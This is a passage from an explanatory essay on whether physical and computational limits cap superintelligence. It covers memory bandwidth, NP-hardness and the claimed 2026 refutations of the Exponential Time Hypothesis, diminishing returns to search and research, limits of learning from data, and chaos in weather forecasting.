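Counting operations leaves out memory. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory and could move data fast enough, but he warned that these often limit performance in practice. He cites a large brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich. Storing the strength of every synapse would have taken 10,000 terabytes, which Izhikevich did not have, so his program had to recompute the brain's wiring at every step. Holding that much data would take the memory of 125,000 H100 chips, although by Carlsmith's central estimate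 a single chip could do the arithmetic.

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), the computer scientist Tim Dettmers bases his case against AGI and superintelligence on physical limits of this kind. He argues that people who predict superintelligence treat computation as an abstract quantity and overlook what he calls "the physical reality of computation". To do anything useful, a computer has to bring data from far apart to the same spot. A larger memory is on average further from the circuits that use it, so reaching it takes more time and energy.

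An H100 chip can read about 1.7 trillion 16-bit numbers from its main memory each second and do about 10^15 operations, so it must do about 600 operations per number to use its full arithmetic capacity. When a language model writes a reply for one user, the chip does only two operations with most of the model's numbers per word fragment, a multiplication and an addition. This leaves more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity unused. Companies get around this by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the model serves all of them. Copies of one AI system can share memory in the same way, which brains cannot do, but each copy still needs its own space for whatever it is working on.

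Dettmers also contends that chips have almost stopped improving. In his account, performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and later gains came from steps that engineers can take only once. They moved memory closer to the processor, added circuits specialised for the main calculation in neural networks, and cut the precision of numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, which leaves little more to cut. Since he also thinks that each further step in AI performance takes exponentially more resources, he expects growth in computing power to stop producing worthwhile gains within a few years.

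Dan Fu, a computer scientist who works on making AI software run faster, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He accepts that hardware has limits but denies that AI is near them. He says recent training runs used only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity. He adds that the models people were judging in 2025 were trained on older and smaller clusters of chips than companies were then putting into service, so the effect of the newer hardware had yet to appear.

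Fu's reply is effective against a forecast that progress will stop soon, but less so against the underlying argument, because using chips perfectly would give at most a fivefold gain, and that too is a gain engineers can make only once. Genewein and colleagues partly agree with Dettmers. They warn that as models grow, moving data within and between chips can come to take up most of the time, so adding chips helps less and less unless engineers find new kinds of hardware or faster connections.

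Such hardware is conceivable. One reader of Dettmers's post objected that it overlooks memristors, electronic components that store a number as a resistance. A memristor circuit can multiply a signal by a number where that number is stored, much as a synapse does, without having to fetch it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an 8-bit multiplication takes about 3,000 transistors in a digital circuit but only four to eight in an analogue one. Analogue circuits are noisier, however, so making them precise takes the extra resources that Cannell describes.

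If Dettmers is right that a dollar will never buy more computation than it does now, the combined growth rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate would fall only from about 11-fold to 7.5-fold a year, for as long as the trends in spending and algorithms lasted. The loss of hardware improvements would matter more once companies could no longer afford to keep raising their spending. His argument is a serious reason to expect slower and more expensive progress, but it does not show that progress must stop at the human level, because a company that can afford one human-level system on today's chips can build a second data centre and run another.

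### More operations and more intelligence

Physics therefore allows machines to compute far more than a brain, mainly because they can be larger and use more power, but they would not necessarily be more intelligent. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could already do about 4 × 10^17 operations per second, four times the top of Carlsmith's main range, and nobody had a program that would make it think like a person. Genewein and colleagues observe that giving more computing power to a brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess; the large gains have come from methods that search less.

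Intelligence does not simply rise with the number of neurons in a brain. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but almost all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Its cerebral cortex has only about a third as many neurons as ours.

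## Problems that stay hard however much computing power is added

Brute-force search fails on most realistic problems because the number of possibilities usually grows much faster than the available computing power. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies this growth. Some critics of superintelligence infer from the theory that even an enormous machine could solve only slightly larger problems than a person can.

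### How cost grows with size

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes about n³ multiplications by the method students learn. Trying every setting of n on/off switches takes 2^n attempts. Suppose a company buys 1,000 times more computing power. In the same time as before, it can now multiply tables with ten times as many rows, since 10³ is 1,000. But if it could previously try every setting of 60 switches, it can now handle only about 70, because each added switch doubles the work and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024.

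The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains those for which anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however hard it was to find. In 3-SAT, the standard example, the task is to decide whether n switches can be set to obey every rule in a list, where each rule mentions at most three switches. One rule might be that switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is off. Checking one setting of the switches is easy, but there are 2^n possible settings.

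A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, and so are thousands of problems in scheduling, packing and circuit design. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them, and most complexity theorists believe none exists. This is the conjecture that P and NP are different, and it has no accepted proof.

### The travelling salesman

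The travelling-salesman problem, which is NP-hard, asks for the shortest round trip through n cities. A computer that checked 10^15 routes a second would need about a minute for 20 cities, ten years for 25 and 140 million years for 30. A method from 1962 reuses the best routes through smaller groups of cities and takes about n² × 2^n steps. At 10^15 steps a second, a computer using this method could solve the problem for 30 cities in a thousandth of a second, but for only about 69 cities in a century.

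Yet in 2006 David Applegate, Robert Bixby and colleagues proved that they had the shortest route through 85,900 points, which came from a chip design at Bell Laboratories. The number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. They began with an easier problem, in which a route may use fractions of a road, so its answer could not be longer than the shortest real route. They then kept adding conditions that every real route meets but the current fractional answer did not. These conditions raised the minimum length until it equalled the length of a route they already had. The computation took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

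Finding a good route is much easier than proving that it is the shortest. Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, had found the shortest route through the 85,900 points before anyone proved that it was the shortest, using a program that repeatedly improves a route by swapping a few of its links. On a map of 1.9 million of the world's towns, his best route is less than 0.05% longer than the proven lower limit for any route. Nobody knows the shortest route. Although the problem is NP-hard in general, a superintelligence that found the shortest route on this map would save less than one kilometre in 2,000.

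### Whether hardness caps intelligence

Many tasks that people hope a superintelligence would do, such as planning, designing molecules or proving theorems, include NP-hard problems. If the computation needed to solve them really grows as 2^n, where n is the number of yes-or-no choices in the problem, a machine with a million times more computing power than a person can handle only about 20 more choices in the same time. Critics conclude that AI will never be much better than people at such tasks.

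The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that this argument depends on many questionable premises. One is that the worst cases are typical. NP-hardness concerns methods that must solve every instance, but real instances often have structure that a program can use, as the 85,900 points did. Engineers who check chip designs routinely solve 3-SAT puzzles with millions of switches, while the same programs fail on some random puzzles with a few hundred.

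Some problems are hard by design, such as breaking a modern cipher. These ciphers can use 256-bit keys, of which there are 2^256. If a conventional computer tried every key and erased just one bit for each, at the Landauer limit and at room temperature, the search would take about three trillion times the energy that the Sun will give off in its lifetime. To read an encrypted message, a superintelligence would have to steal the key or find a flaw in the cipher, and nobody has proved that no such flaw exists.

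Another premise is that a task needs an exact answer. Approximate answers are often good enough, as with the map of towns, but they too can be hard to get. In a 3-SAT puzzle whose rules each mention three different switches, setting the switches at random satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some setting satisfies all the rules.

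People face the same limits. No experiment has shown that a human brain can solve large NP-hard problems in general, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* points out that if complexity forbade general intelligence, we would not have it. Complexity therefore gives no reason to expect a limit at the human level in particular. A sceptic can answer that the same limits might keep machines only slightly better than humans. This is plausible for problems without useful structure, such as guessing a cryptographic key, but less so for science and engineering, where people have kept finding shortcuts.

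Better algorithms can speed up a calculation more than faster machines can, but they have limits too. The mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. In November 2026 OpenAI published a claimed proof that growth in the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers can be reduced from n³ to n^2.25 and no further, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). If it is correct, 1,000 times more computing power could eventually handle tables about 21 times as large instead of 10 times as large, and no intelligence could improve on that exponent within the model of arithmetic that the proof assumes.

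Gwern adds that a small advantage in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. A problem's theoretical difficulty can also matter very little. For example, perfect play in chess on an n-by-n board provably takes exponential time, but programs beat every human on the ordinary board because they only need to make fewer mistakes than their opponents.

The usefulness of complexity theory as a guide is disputed. *10 quick takes about AGI*, another forum post, argues that it has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or people, since its results mostly concern fully general methods on ever larger inputs. The LessWrong commenter calls it a decent heuristic, especially when it deals with approximate answers to average cases. NP-hardness is a good reason to doubt that anyone will solve all large instances of a problem exactly, but the critics seem unable to conclude much more from it.

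### A proof that learning human-like cognition is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024) applied complexity theory to machine learning in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. Her learning method has to produce a program, no larger than a given size, that chooses suitable behaviour in new situations. The program only has to do this somewhat more often than random guessing would.

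If a method could always do this in polynomial time, it could also be used to solve another problem. Suppose we know that either some small program fits a set of data perfectly or no small program fits it better than chance. To find out which is true, we could run the method and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist. But earlier work showed that this decision is NP-hard, so the learning method cannot exist unless computers that use random numbers can solve every NP problem in polynomial time, which few experts believe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly create human-like or human-level cognition this way, and that AI systems built in the near future will at best be decoys.

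In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable*, published the same year, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method works for every possible pattern of situations and behaviour, including ones as scrambled as a coded message, but the engineer only has to learn the pattern that humans actually produce. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely, show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns, and allow for inductive bias, the tendency of each learning system to find some kinds of pattern more easily than others.

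This objection seems decisive. If one replaced situations with photographs and behaviour with labels, van Rooij and colleagues' reasoning would show that nobody can train a program to recognise cats. The standard they set is also very low. Language models already choose suitable replies far more often than random guessing would, which is hard to explain if no method can learn human behaviour.

### The halting problem and Gödel's theorem

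Some problems can't be solved by any general method, however much computing power is available. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that ran the first on the second's own code and then did the opposite of what the first predicted. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable.

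A superintelligence running on a computer could not answer every mathematical question or predict what every program will do, but it could settle many individual cases. In 2024, an online group proved that any five-state, two-symbol Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops does so within 47,176,870 steps. The maximum for six states is unknown but vastly larger. A better mathematician might find it, though no single program can find the maximum for every number of states.

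The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that these theorems don't limit people, because a person can see that the statement Gödel constructed for a given system is true. But the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and nobody can be sure that their own reasoning is consistent. If their argument did work, it would show that computers lack an ability people have, rather than that all minds share a limit.

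### The claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP are different, NP-hard problems might take fewer than exponentially many steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every method for solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Hundreds of papers have assumed ETH to show that other problems are hard.

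On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the hypothesis false, and Anthropic published a separate proof by its model Claude. The DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues cites both as "candidate refutations". Each proof gives a method that takes roughly 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, with an unstated constant in the exponent. Because √(log n) grows faster than log log n, the exponent falls below cn for large enough n, however small c is.

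*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's method using a puzzle with three switches and two rules. The first rule requires at least one of switches 1 and 2 to be on, and the second requires the same of switches 2 and 3. Five of the eight settings obey both. If the rules shared no switch, one could count the solutions to each separately and multiply the counts, which saves a great deal of work in large puzzles. To separate the rules, the method replaces switch 2 in the second rule with the blend (1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3. At T = 0 the puzzle is unchanged. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. As T varies, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T, so its value and slope at T = 1 are enough to recover the original total of 5 at T = 0. Large puzzles give a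 curve instead of a line, and the method has to split them at several values of T.

OpenAI says its model found the proof on 16 October and that the proof passed a check the next day in Lean, a language in which computers verify each step of a proof. A group led by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine the proof, but Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* quotes their warning that nobody should treat their participation as certification. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the verdict was still pending on 7 November.

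By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that the exponential time hypothesis is false. That day, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that the Lean version establishes a slightly weaker bound. The blogger had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simpler refutation. The hypothesis is very likely false, given two companies' proofs, a machine check and several independent simplifications, although the review group has not published a verdict.

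The practical effect is close to nil so far. Dias and Lima calculate that, with a hidden constant of 3, OpenAI's general method is guaranteed to be faster than brute force only once a puzzle has around 10^126 switches. By common estimates, all the stars and galaxies we can see contain only some 10^80 atoms. When they traced the constants through the proof for puzzles with few rules per switch, the threshold was a number of switches and rules more than a billion binary digits long. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) is about reducing the corresponding threshold for the other method.

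Even a far better constant would make little difference. If it were 1, then for a puzzle with 1,000 switches and few rules per switch, a thousandfold increase in computing power would add about 28 switches instead of ten. The best older methods for 3-SAT, which take about 1.31^n steps, already gain about 26 from the same increase.

Most of the hardness results also survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that researchers can instead use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out algorithms that take 2^(n^0.99) steps, or 2^(n^c) steps for any other fixed c below 1, and the new algorithms are slower than that. For the travelling-salesman problem on a flat map, ETH had ruled out anything substantially faster than 2^√n steps, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis gives almost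 the same limit. That limit still leaves room for fairly large gains from added computing power. If the problem took exactly 2^√n steps, 1,000 times more computing power would increase the number of cities that could be handled from 10,000 to about 12,100.

The refutation helps with some problems more than others. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) names several that would gain faster methods, such as finding the largest group of points in a network with no links between them, but adds that problems whose solution must form one connected piece do not evidently benefit. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* notes that the result does not break existing encryption. In an AFP interview published in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he expected that almost no one would see immediate consequences, while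 Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, said the result might lead to much more efficient computing.

The episode matters more for how far to trust a limit that rests on a conjecture. Experts built on ETH for more than 25 years, and it was probably false. P ≠ NP is a weaker claim with broader support, but it is also unproven. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed to have proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a table. The permanent of a table with rows a, b and c, d is ad + bc, and the conjecture implies that computing it for large tables takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, no human mathematician has checked the company's proof. Root.cz reports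 that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off.

A proof that P and NP are not equal would make the worst-case limit permanent, but it would not refute Gwern, whose argument does not depend on their being equal. If they were equal, and someone found a practical method, much of the critics' argument would fail and most encryption could be broken. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports talk of unpublished results in this area, but these rumours are not evidence either way.

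### Returns to search

Extra computing power can bring smaller and smaller gains even on problems that are not NP-hard. In the early 1980s, Joe Condon and Ken Thompson tested their chess machine Belle at different search depths. Increasing the depth from four half-moves to five raised its rating by about 335 points, but going from eight to nine added only about 120. Each extra half-move takes five or six times as much work, so the gain per doubling of search fell from about 130 points to about 50. Common estimates for later engines are around 50 to 70 points per doubling, with smaller gains at long thinking times.

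Measured in rating points, this is a poor return, because the amount of search has to grow exponentially to add a constant number of points. But the rating scale is logarithmic. At 60 rating points per doubling, 100 times more search adds about 400, and a player with a 400-point lead is expected to score ten times as much as the opponent. The ratio of its score to a fixed opponent's therefore grows roughly with the square root of the computing power. Whether the returns are poor depends on which measure matters. By either measure, the gains must end once an engine plays perfectly.

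In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that exponential growth in computing power has typically brought only linear improvement in what computers can do, and that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He is disputing the claim that self-improving machines would improve faster and faster until they far surpassed people. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call such sustained growth a strong assumption.

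Diminishing returns limit capability only if they fall quickly enough. They do in Chalmers's example, where each gain is half the one before it. If the first gain were 10% and later gains were a half, a third and a quarter of it (5%, 3.3%, 2.5%) and so on, capability would have no upper limit. But it would take about 600 generations to double and six billion to grow tenfold, which is a ceiling for practical purposes. Thorstad's readers therefore need to know how quickly returns fall before they can infer a low ceiling.

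### Returns to research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much research effort progress requires in several industries. They found that by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to sustain Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. For the American economy as a whole, they estimated that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

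Ord sets out the equation that economists use for this pattern:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, to allow for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β measures what Ord calls the fishing-out effect, in which later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones. If L stays constant and β is above zero, A grows more slowly than exponentially but never stops rising.

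Bloom and colleagues' figure gives a rough estimate of β for chips. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 would multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, and research effort rose 18-fold over that period. If twice as many researchers produce twice as much, β is about 0.2, and each doubling takes around 15% more research than the last. Thorstad cites this case as evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it is also one of the largest sustained improvements in any technology. Other fields have done much worse, and nobody knows which field research on intelligence will resemble.

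The equation cannot produce a ceiling, so any ceiling must come from something it omits. Ord allows for conceptual limits, such as perfect play in a game, which cannot be improved on, and practical ones, such as the size of a computing budget. Genewein and colleagues report that the scaling laws for AI models, which relate performance to computing power, have predicted improvements well over a limited range but eventually level off and sometimes break down.

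To show how growth can meet a limit, Ord subtracts a small term from the equation for exponential growth:

rate of growth = kA − kA²/K

K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate far below it. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, which is too small a difference to detect in any real measurement of AI progress. A smooth upward trend is therefore compatible with a ceiling a hundred times higher or a million times higher. The room left for improvement is sometimes easier to estimate for a single task. Mathematicians have proved a limit on how much improvement is still possible for the map of 1.9 million towns, but nobody has a comparable bound for designing a drug or running a company.

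## How much can be learned and predicted from limited data

If a drug designer's data fit two theories equally well, more computing power will not show which is right. Even with the right theory, a forecast can fail because nobody measured the starting conditions precisely enough. These limits would apply to a machine of any intelligence, so its possible advantage over people in learning and prediction depends on how far people are from reaching them.

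### What a perfect reasoner could learn

In his short story *That Alien Message* (May 2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people learn far less from their evidence than they could. In the story, stars all over the sky begin to change brightness, one per second, so that observers on Earth receive a string of bits. After a month and a half they have about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture on a 512-by-256 grid. A civilisation with an average IQ of 140 on today's scale studies the picture for ten years and narrows the possibilities to two theories. Either it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, or it shows a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. A second picture counts against the grid theory, and a third lets physicists correct their laws of motion for the other universe.

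Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. Over a fall of one metre, the two theories differ by something like a nanometre, which no webcam can show, so three frames might be enough to suggest general relativity but could not confirm it.

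The story is fiction and proves nothing by itself, but the history of relativity gives the claim some support. By the 1880s astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Some suspected an unseen planet. In 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity and no new measurements of Mercury, so physicists had gone a generation with the data they needed but without the idea. In the case of the Higgs boson, however, physicists needed new data. Theorists proposed the particle in 1964, but their theory did not predict its mass, and it took a giant collider to find it in 2012.

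Yudkowsky's standard of efficiency is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 and AIXI uses to make its predictions. As in the Legg-Hutter score, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The ideal learner discards programs that the data contradict, then judges how likely each next bit is by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that output it. Suppose the learner has seen 0101. A 5-bit program that repeats 01 forever outputs 0 next, while a 9-bit program that prints 0101 and then only 1s outputs 1. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so if these were the only candidates, the learner would put the chance of a 0 at 16/17, or about 94%.

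This learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose a K-bit program generates the data without any randomness. Each time the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight voted for the wrong bit, and the learner discards them. The weights start with a total of at most 1, so after m mistakes at most 2^(−m) is left. The learner never discards the true program, which has weight 2^(−K), so m cannot exceed K. If a 10,000-bit program generates everything a camera records, the ideal learner will guess wrong about at most 10,000 bits, however long the recording lasts.

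The laws of physics might fit into a few thousand bits, but a program that reproduces the recording must also describe whatever was in front of the camera, which usually takes far more bits. A perfect learner might therefore find general laws quickly and still need many observations to learn particular facts, such as how one patient's tumour differs from another's.

Inefficient learners need more data, but not always far more. One yes-or-no observation can on average rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses, so identifying one of a trillion equally likely hypotheses takes at least 40 observations. A learner that ruled out only a quarter each time would need about 96.

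### Theories that fit the same data

Some theories make exactly the same predictions, so no evidence can separate them. Philosophers call this underdetermination. In Newton's physics, for example, no measurement can show whether the whole solar system is at rest or moving through empty space at a constant speed. If one such theory takes three more bits to write down than the other, Solomonoff induction permanently gives it an eighth of the other's weight. This preference comes only from the rule that shorter programs count for more, and a different programming language could reverse it. The preference doesn't affect forecasts, since both theories predict the same things.

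The problem is more serious when theories fit the existing data equally well but predict different results from an intervention. Suppose that 80% of people who take a supplement are healthy ten years later, compared with 60% of those who don't. The supplement may work, or careful people may both take supplements and look after themselves in other ways. If nobody recorded how careful people were, a billion more records of the same kind would not settle the question. A trial that assigned the supplement at random would settle it, but would take ten years.

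Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, bases a general argument against an all-powerful superintelligence on this need for contact with the world. He argues that a system that only thinks cannot learn anything about the world that its stored data do not already contain, so more reasoning brings diminishing returns. In one of his examples, a program could use crime figures and social statistics to estimate when and where crimes are likely, but it could not predict which person will commit which crime, because nobody has data on people's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment. New data also take time to collect, since many experiments have to run in real time.

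This is a strong argument against a machine limited to a fixed set of data. Heylighen goes further, saying that no AI system could gather the data it needs on its own. But no human scientist could either, and a machine might direct laboratories or ask people to run experiments for it. Heylighen also accepts that neural networks might find patterns that people have missed in existing data, such as the molecular causes of different cancers. The advantage of a better reasoner therefore depends partly on how much undiscovered structure remains in existing data.

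### Learners with limited computing power

Solomonoff induction is a poor guide to that, because it ignores the cost of the search. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for learners that have only so much computing time. Among all programs P that run within the time limit, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here X is the data, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. The length of the best program is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure this learner can find in them. The other term measures what looks random to the learner.

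A million tosses of a fair coin have almost no epiplexity, because a tiny program that gives every outcome a 50% chance predicts them as well as any other. The same is true of a million bits that a good cipher generates from a 256-bit key. Someone with unlimited time could try every key and then describe the whole sequence in little more than 256 bits, but to a learner who cannot do that, the bits look random. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that secure random-number generators exist. If the aliens in Yudkowsky's story had encrypted their pictures well, his physicists would have learned nothing from them.

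Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on rows of 64 cells, each either on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps. With one rule, the models soon predicted almost perfectly. With another, called rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as they used more computing power, because the rule creates moving patterns that a learner can recognise and follow. All three rules are equally short, so one cannot tell from a rule's length how much a limited learner can find in its results.

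In a further test with rule 30, the researchers hid some of the starting cells. The computing power the model needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, so making full use of the available evidence soon took too much computation.

These results partly support Yudkowsky. Finzi and colleagues argue that more computing power typically lets a learner extract more structure from the same data and leaves less that looks random. A machine with more computing power than people have could therefore learn more from evidence they have already collected. But ciphers show that no computer anyone could build would be able to learn everything that Solomonoff induction could. The measure also doesn't show whether the structure is useful. When Finzi and colleagues applied it to a collection of small photographs, more than 99% of the information was unpredictable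 detail, such as the exact value of each pixel.

Better learners do not always need longer programs. In one experiment with rule 54, a model that could work through the intermediate steps suddenly did better than the others once it had enough computing power. The researchers think it had probably learned the short rule itself, so it did not need to store a lot of knowledge about moving patterns.

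### Errors that double

Someone who knows the rules of a system exactly may still be unable to predict it. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A standard example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with

4x(1 − x)

Starting from 0.3, the next values are 0.84, 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02, to two decimal places. Writing x as sin²θ, where θ is an angle, shows why the sequence is chaotic. Then 4x(1 − x) equals 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which is sin²(2θ). So each step doubles the angle and any error in it.

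If an error doubles at each step, an initial error of one part in a million grows about a millionfold in 20 steps (2^20 is roughly a million), and the forecast is then worthless. Making the first measurement a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast to about 30 steps, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more. Unlimited computing power would not extend it further, because the later values depend on digits of the starting number that nobody measured.

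Other facts about the same system are easy to predict. In the long run, x spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and about 20% above 0.9, but only about 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. These frequencies hold no matter how far ahead we look.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that some tasks leave little room for improvement because they are so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. They accept that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding statistical patterns in chaotic systems, but warn that in some systems these patterns change unpredictably.

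Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a pinball bouncing without friction between three round posts, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres apart. Suppose two balls approach a post on parallel paths a tiny distance e apart. Because the post is curved, they hit it at points where the surface differs in angle by at least e/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2e/R to each other. When they reach the next post, they are at least 2Le/R = 5e apart.

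The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, it reaches 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, more than the radius of a post. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to locate the ball more accurately than the width of an atom.

This last step seems wrong for such a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball, the uncertainty principle alone would allow an accuracy of about 10^−17 metres. But the mistake hardly affects the conclusion. Placing the ball ten million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about ten bounces, and heat and tiny flaws in the posts would ruin the forecast long before that.

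### Weather forecasts

Scientists have studied the limits of prediction most thoroughly for the weather. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation from a printed value of 0.506 instead of the stored 0.506127, and the simulated weather eventually became completely different from the original run. In 1969 he argued that the atmosphere may have a stricter limit than the logistic map, where each improvement in measurement adds the same number of steps to the forecast. Each improvement may add less time to a weather forecast than the one before, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones.

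The extra times can then add up to a finite total. Suppose errors take five days to spread to a large storm system from swirls half its size, and each further halving adds 63% as much time as the one before, which is roughly what a standard theory of turbulence implies. Even if forecasters measured ever smaller swirls without end, the total would be 5/(1 − 0.63), or about 13.5 days. With the numbers Lorenz chose for his model, forecasts could reach about an hour ahead for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The argument depends on how much energy the small motions contain, so it does not prove that the real atmosphere has such a limit.

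Weather forecasters often measure skill by the anomaly correlation, which compares the predicted and observed departures from the average for the time of year. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast with no useful information scores about 0. They usually regard 0.6 as the lowest useful score for large pressure patterns, and the best forecasts stay above it for about ten days.

In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used very detailed weather models to estimate the present limit for predicting day-to-day weather outside the tropics, which they put at about ten days. They found that making the errors in the starting conditions ten times smaller would extend the limit by up to five days, which fits the usual figure of two weeks. Beyond the limit, a detailed forecast still contains storms but puts them in the wrong places, so its typical error is about 41% larger than the error from always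 predicting the seasonal average.

AI models trained on decades of past weather have improved forecasts, but have extended their useful range only slightly. In December 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that their model GenCast beat the leading physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures, at lead times of up to 15 days. That percentage counts wins by any margin. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put its own AI model into regular use in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025, and said that its set of AI forecasts, each with a slightly different starting point, remained skilful for 18 to 24 hours longer than the older physics-based set.

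In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested whether the two-week limit on weather forecasts is real. They used GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, to make two forecasts for every day of 2020. They repeatedly adjusted each forecast's starting conditions to bring the result closer to the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days.

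No forecaster could do this in advance, because the method uses the outcome to choose the starting point. The method shows that there are starting conditions from which the model forecasts well, which is informative only if the model behaves like the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, the error fell by at most 21%, and the benefit was greatest at four days. Much of GraphCast's improvement therefore probably came from starting conditions that compensated for its own faults. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig also found that Pangu-Weather does not reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, which causes Lorenz's limit. If GraphCast has the same weakness, it would make the weather look more predictable than it is.

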